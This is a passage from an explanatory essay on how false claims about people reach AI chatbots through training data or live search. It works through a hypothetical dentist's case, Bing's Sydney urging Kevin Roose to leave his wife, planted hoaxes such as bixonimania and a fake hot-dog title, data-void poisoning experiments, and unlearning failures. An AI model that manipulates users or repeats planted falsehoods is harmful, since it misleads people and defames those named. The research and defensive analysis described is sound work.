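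Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, are stricter about papers in which the references serve as data. If a review reports that five of 100 articles mention a drug's side effect, and those five don't exist, the reviewer has fabricated evidence. Resnik and Hosseini argue that this can count as misconduct even if it was unintentional, because anyone who uses a chatbot without checking its references is ignoring a well-known risk. Such cases may not be unusual, since CIDRAP reports that review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers.

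Resnik's test doesn't fully address Bauchner and Rivara's valid concern. A phantom reference, however minor, proves that the authors did not read at least one work they cited, which is a reason to doubt the rest of the paper. But it is weak evidence against an experiment whose data other researchers can inspect. Retracting sound results because of one bad reference would also remove useful work from the literature, so a public correction seems the better default for papers like the one that cited Cabanac.

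For the person falsely credited, either remedy fixes only one paper at a time. To clear up "Education governance and datafication", someone would have to contact the journals that published the dozens of papers citing it, and some journals may not reply. Checking references before publication would be much easier. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one large scan at about four cents per paper, although a person would still have to review anything the program flagged.

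## How false claims reach later AI systems

Once a false claim about someone is on a public page, a later AI system can learn it in training (the training route) or find it through search while answering (the retrieval route).

A false claim usually reaches search tools faster than it reaches a model through training, and it is easier to remove from them. Suppose a volunteer adds the false claim about Maren Quillby's lost licence to the town wiki on a Monday. A search tool may find the line on Tuesday. Training usually takes months. An automated program has to copy the page into a collection of web text, the page has to pass the developer's filters, and training has to change the model enough for the claim to appear in an answer. If the volunteer later removes the line, search tools will stop finding it once their indexes update. A model that has already learnt the claim will stay the same,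 and it holds no copy of the page that anyone could delete.

### Telling the routes apart

The easiest test is to ask the same question with search off and then on. An accusation that appears only with search on probably came from a web page. One that appears with search off came from the model itself. That doesn't prove the model learnt it from the wiki, because the story about Quillby began as a hallucination and a later model could invent it again.

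To separate learning from reinvention, a researcher can compare a model trained before the wiki line appeared with one trained afterwards, and ask both about other dentists too. Suppose the older model accuses Quillby in 2% of its answers and the newer one in 9%, while the rate for other dentists goes from 2% to 3%. The wiki could then account for

(9% − 2%) − (3% − 2%) = 6 percentage points

Comparing the answers about other dentists shows whether the newer model makes more accusations in general. If the newer model repeated an odd detail from the wiki line, such as an invented case number, that would be even better evidence that the claim came from there, because a coincidental match would be unlikely.

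When an AI system retrieves a false claim through search, the links under its answer can help investigators trace the source, but they aren't very reliable. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. A better check is to take the suspect page down, wait for the search index to update, and ask the same question again.

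Few published accusations have gone through any of these tests. For example, Microsoft's Copilot accused the court reporter Martin Bernklau of committing crimes he had covered for years, according to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*. His name presumably appeared beside those crimes on many genuine pages, so the mix-up could have happened during training or during a search.

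### Kevin Roose and the hostile chatbots

The best-known example of the training route involves Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*. In February 2023 he spent two hours talking to the new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The *Times* put the story on its front page (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*), and Microsoft soon restricted the chatbot.

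For months afterwards, readers sent Roose screenshots of other chatbots being hostile about him. The harshest answer came from a version of Llama 3, which Meta released more than a year after the Bing conversation and which had no connection with Microsoft. In a Longreads extract from Roose's 2024 column, a user asks it "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" and gets a rant several paragraphs long, ending "I hate Kevin Roose." According to *AI Gossip*, Google's Gemini gave a milder answer, that his focus on sensationalism could get in the way of deeper analysis.

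Roose thinks that developers scraped stories about Sydney from the web and trained other models on them, and that these models learnt to connect his name with a chatbot's downfall. In a passage that Bjarnason quotes in *The LLM honeymoon phase is about to end*, Roose calls this "My theory" and says that conversations with AI researchers, including some who had worked on Bing, support it.

Part of the theory is very likely true, because developers train models on web text and the web was full of this story. Gwern makes the same argument in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* about Sydney's personality, which users could call up in a later Llama model that Meta had released without the usual assistant training. But Roose goes further when he writes that the systems "saw me as a threat". A model can have learned the story without being hostile to him, and there are at least four other explanations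 for the answers.

The question to Llama was leading. It presupposed that the model had feelings about Roose, and "these days" hinted that they had changed.

Role play could account for the rest. As Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains, a model in its first stage of training has no default personality and takes on roles in response to its input. Later training makes its manner steadier, but not perfectly steady. If a model has learnt the Sydney story, a question about its feelings towards Roose could easily prompt it to play the wronged chatbot. Within six weeks of the Bing conversation, McGregor's *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (2023) had compared it to improvised theatre. This explanation still requires the model to have learnt the story in training, but not to hold a grudge against Roose.

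The models may also have been summarising what people had written. Bjarnason argues that they only echoed a widespread dislike of Roose. Krueger and Osler reply that, as far as they know, nobody had accused him of sensationalism or of manipulating Sydney. That is hard to believe, because people argued about his front-page story all over the web, and Krueger and Osler don't describe any search for such criticism. But Bjarnason doesn't count hostile comments either, and his remark that the usual response online to Roose's name is "I hate that guy" reads more like a joke than a finding. Someone could settle the point by searching an archive of web pages from 2023.

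Finally, some of the chatbots may have found criticism through live search. Roose later tried to improve his reputation by adding flattering text for AI systems to his website, and chatbots began to praise him within days. Developers don't normally retrain models that quickly, so if the new text caused the change, it did so through search. Roose told readers he couldn't rule out coincidence. He had also added an obvious joke that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon, which ChatGPT found but described as humorous and untrue. A false statement that a dentist had lost her licence would be harder to recognise because it isn't absurd.

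The Bing conversation, the publicity, and some hostile answers from unrelated models are well documented. The claim that the publicity caused the hostility is an inference. The answers are also a skewed sample, because readers who got polite answers about Roose had no reason to send him screenshots.

A fairer test could still compare Llama 2 with Llama 3. Meta says Llama 2's pretraining text ends in September 2022, five months before the Bing conversation, and Llama 3's ends later. Neither model has a search tool unless the user adds one. Anyone can download both and ask each a few hundred neutral and leading questions about Roose and other technology columnists. If only Llama 3 turned hostile, and only towards Roose, his theory would look much stronger. If Llama 3 did so only when asked about its feelings, role play would be the better explanation.

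Even then, Roose's case would be a poor basis for predicting what will happen to Quillby, because he had a front-page story and worldwide coverage, while she has one line on a wiki.

### Planted falsehoods

A false claim is easier to trace when its inventor knows exactly when it first appeared. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by screens. In early 2024 her team mentioned it in blog posts and two preprints. They made the hoax easy to spot. The lead author's name means roughly "lying loser", his university doesn't exist, and one preprint states that it is entirely made up.

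Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some users got such answers after asking about the condition by name, others after only describing symptoms. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that chatbots first suggested allergies or conjunctivitis, and offered bixonimania only after ruling out more ordinary causes.

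She designed the project to show students how training data works, and she traces the answers to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training. But the dates suggest that at least the earliest answers came from web search. The first blog post appeared in March 2024, and Copilot was describing the disease a month later. That left very little time to collect the text, train a model and release it, but a search could have found the post. Later answers could have come from training data or search, and asking with search off would have helped to show which.

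A peer-reviewed journal also published a paper that cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes the paper made chatbots treat the condition as more credible, though she doesn't report a before-and-after comparison. The journal retracted the paper in March 2026, and several AI systems gave correct answers after the press had covered the hoax. Bixonimania went from a web page to a journal and on to AI systems, which is most of the route an accusation against Quillby would have to take, although a person invented bixonimania and it accused nobody.

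The second planted claim was about a real person. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote on his own website that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, citing a contest that never took place. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that Google and ChatGPT were repeating this as fact within 24 hours. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. The security writer Bruce Schneier discussed the case under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data*, but 24 hours is far too short for training, so the systems had clearly retrieved the claim from the web.

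Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone had ever searched for the subject, so Germain's page had no competition. Quillby is in a similar position because few people have written about her licence.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published an article claiming she had beaten Germain at a later contest, but the AI system still named him as champion. Germain thinks his claim had an advantage because his BBC article and some blog posts had repeated it, even though the BBC article explained that it was false. If he is right, a debunking can make a false claim easier to find, as Jonathan Turley's own article did for the accusation against him. But the same coverage apparently helped Grok expose the hoax. A comment on Schneier's blog quotes an answer from Grok that describes the contest as nonexistent and Germain's page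 as deliberately fake.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) went beyond anecdotes like these two with a larger experiment, reported in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They chose 56 topics in "data voids", where the web has little reliable information, published one page on each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Content from their pages, or a link to them, appeared in 31% of answers, and in 42.3% for pages on the more visible sites.

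The systems used or cited the planted content in 29.6% of answers and included a warning in only 26.8% of those cases, so about 22% of all answers passed it on without a warning. Sceptical questions helped slightly. Guerra and colleagues found no large effect of the question's tone or the choice of system, but their sample was too small to rule out modest effects.

A single page can be enough when nothing else covers the subject. The wiki line about Quillby might be harder to find than these pages, which were written to be found, because it is one sentence among many. But a patient who asks about her will almost certainly type her name, and the wiki may be one of the few pages that contain it.

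### What NewsGuard's audits measure

The most widely quoted figures on chatbots and falsehoods come from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard links both changes to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable pages.

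Much of the increase came from the chatbots answering more questions. In 2024 they answered 69% of the questions and gave false answers to 18%, so 26% of their answers were false. That share rose to 35%, well short of doubling.

The figure also varies widely from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a rate of 20%, a month before the 35%. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. That audit used ten false claims, so one claim that every chatbot repeated would have added ten percentage points to the rate.

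The wording of the questions matters even more. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* explains that NewsGuard asks about each claim in three ways: neutrally, in a leading way that assumes the claim is true, and maliciously, to try to get round the chatbot's safeguards. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* reports that in a NewsGuard test of voice assistants, ChatGPT failed on 5% of neutral questions, 10% of leading ones and 50% of malicious ones, or 22% overall. Someone choosing a dentist has no reason to ask a malicious question, so the neutral and leading rates are closer to that person's experience than the overall rate.

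In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread. They left out malicious questions, and the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise. The summaries above search results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the stories most of the time. This fits the court cases, in which the claims known to have lost people business came from search summaries. However, NPR counted muddled answers as failures, so its failure rate isn't comparable with NewsGuard's.

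These percentages don't measure the risk to Quillby. NewsGuard chooses claims that are already spreading and that its staff have proved false, so fact-checkers and reporters have often written about them. A chatbot that searches for the monastery finds those articles. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. If he is right, a private person with one false page and no published denial is worse off than the subject of a notorious rumour. But the audits suggest that chatbots can use good evidence when they find it, so the licensing board's register would probably help Quillby if search tools could read it.

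### How often a model must meet a fact

The number of pages matters much more for the training route. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each trivia question. The large open model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly with around ten such documents, and more than 55% with around 10,000. To test whether facts with many documents were simply easier, the researchers also trained a smaller model without some of the relevant documents. Its accuracy fell on the questions those documents covered, which suggests that the documents themselves improved accuracy.

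The variety of wordings in which a claim appears matters, as well as the number of times it appears. In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small models on biographies of invented people. When each person had one biography in fixed wording, a model could learn to reproduce the text but mostly failed to answer questions about it. When the same facts appeared in several wordings, it could answer questions about people it had never been questioned on.

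Models also lose facts during training. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted passages about invented facts into a model's training data. Each time the model was trained on a passage, it became slightly more likely to output the fact, but this effect faded as training continued on other text. If a fact appears too rarely, the effect fades before the fact appears again.

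A model therefore has only a small chance of learning the accusation against Quillby from a line on a town wiki and one local news article, particularly if the article copied the line. Her neighbours could raise that chance by posting the story in their own words. There is no fixed number of pages at which a claim becomes dangerous, because larger models learn more from rare text, and BLOOM dates from 2022. But at present, search seems a much greater risk to private people, because it can pick up a claim from a single page.

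Training can also spread corrections. NPR reports that Wack and other researchers found that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers about a false claim. Roose's critics and defenders both wrote enough for a model to learn from, but someone would have to write about Quillby before a model could learn a correction about her.

### Model collapse is a different problem

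Model collapse often comes up in discussions of AI-made text in training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a model on human text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. The models got steadily worse, first losing rare material and eventually producing repetitive nonsense.

Sampling explains why rare material goes first. Suppose something appears in a fraction p of a model's output, and the next model trains on N samples from it. The chance that none of the samples contains it is

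(1 − p)ᴺ

If a fact has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each training sample, the chance that it appears in none of 10,000 independent samples is about 37%. A model can't pass on a fact that is missing from its training data, so the fact is permanently lost unless an outside source reintroduces it.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't throw away human text with each new model. They tested what happens when each round's machine-made data replaces the old data, and when it is added to everything collected so far. In a simple statistical model, the error grew in proportion to the number of rounds when data was replaced, but never exceeded π²/6 (about 1.64) times its first-round value when data accumulated. Their experiments with language and image models showed the same contrast. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves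 found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data in each round.

Accumulation is closer to what happens on the web, where old pages mostly stay up beside new ones, so total collapse seems unlikely. But both papers measure how well a model reproduces a whole body of text, and a model can do that well while repeating one false accusation. Collapse might even remove the accusation against Quillby, since rare details are lost first, but the facts of her real career would be lost too. Accumulation protects the model's quality by keeping old text, which may include the wiki page.

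### Getting a claim out again

Correcting the page is the most direct way to keep search tools from retrieving the false claim. If the wiki deletes the line about Quillby, search tools should eventually stop finding it there, but copies on other sites will still be available, as they were in Liu's simulation. Replacing the line with a short denial that links to the register may work better than deleting it, because deletion recreates the data void. However, a summary of the denial could drop the "not" and restate the false claim.

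Developers can also keep a claim out of future models by filtering the training data. This works only if they know about the page and catch its rewordings, and it doesn't change models already in use. With a broad filter for personal information, they wouldn't need to identify each falsehood, but the filter would remove Quillby's denial along with the accusation.

A block on the output, like ChatGPT's on the names of Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley, covers both routes because it works wherever the claim came from. Companies can also block questions. After NPR showed Microsoft the queries that Bing had summarized incorrectly, those queries stopped producing a summary. That is a sensible stopgap, but another user may ask the same question in different words.

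Unlearning is an attempt to remove something from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *TOFU: A Task of Fictitious Unlearning for LLMs* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for it. The researchers trained models on facts about 200 invented authors, then used several unlearning methods to try to remove the facts about some of them. None of the methods came close to making a model behave as if it had never been trained on those facts.

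Even when unlearning appears to work, the effect may not last. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested models after compressing them by rounding their internal numbers, a common way to make models cheaper to run. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten material before compression and 83% after it. These methods had apparently changed the models so slightly that rounding reversed most of the forgetting.

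Unlearning also suits Quillby's problem less well than it suits a leaked address, where forgetting the fact solves the problem. If a model forgets everything it has read about Quillby, it may go back to guessing, which is how the accusation began. She needs it to answer "I don't know" or check the register.

After any remedy, somebody has to check whether the claim comes back, and a few clean answers are weak evidence that it won't. If a model still repeats the claim about Quillby in 2% of its answers, the chance of 50 clean answers in a row is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. It takes about 300 clean answers in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and that result applies to only one wording of the question. The checker should also try leading questions and other languages, and test with search both on and off. With search on, a chatbot may give a clean answer even if the claim is still in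 the model, a concern noyb raised in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case.

The checks also have to continue after the first success. False claims about James Keene came back in different words more than a year after he complained. Quillby doesn't have time to put hundreds of questions to every new model, but a developer could ask them automatically before each release for everyone who has made a justified complaint.
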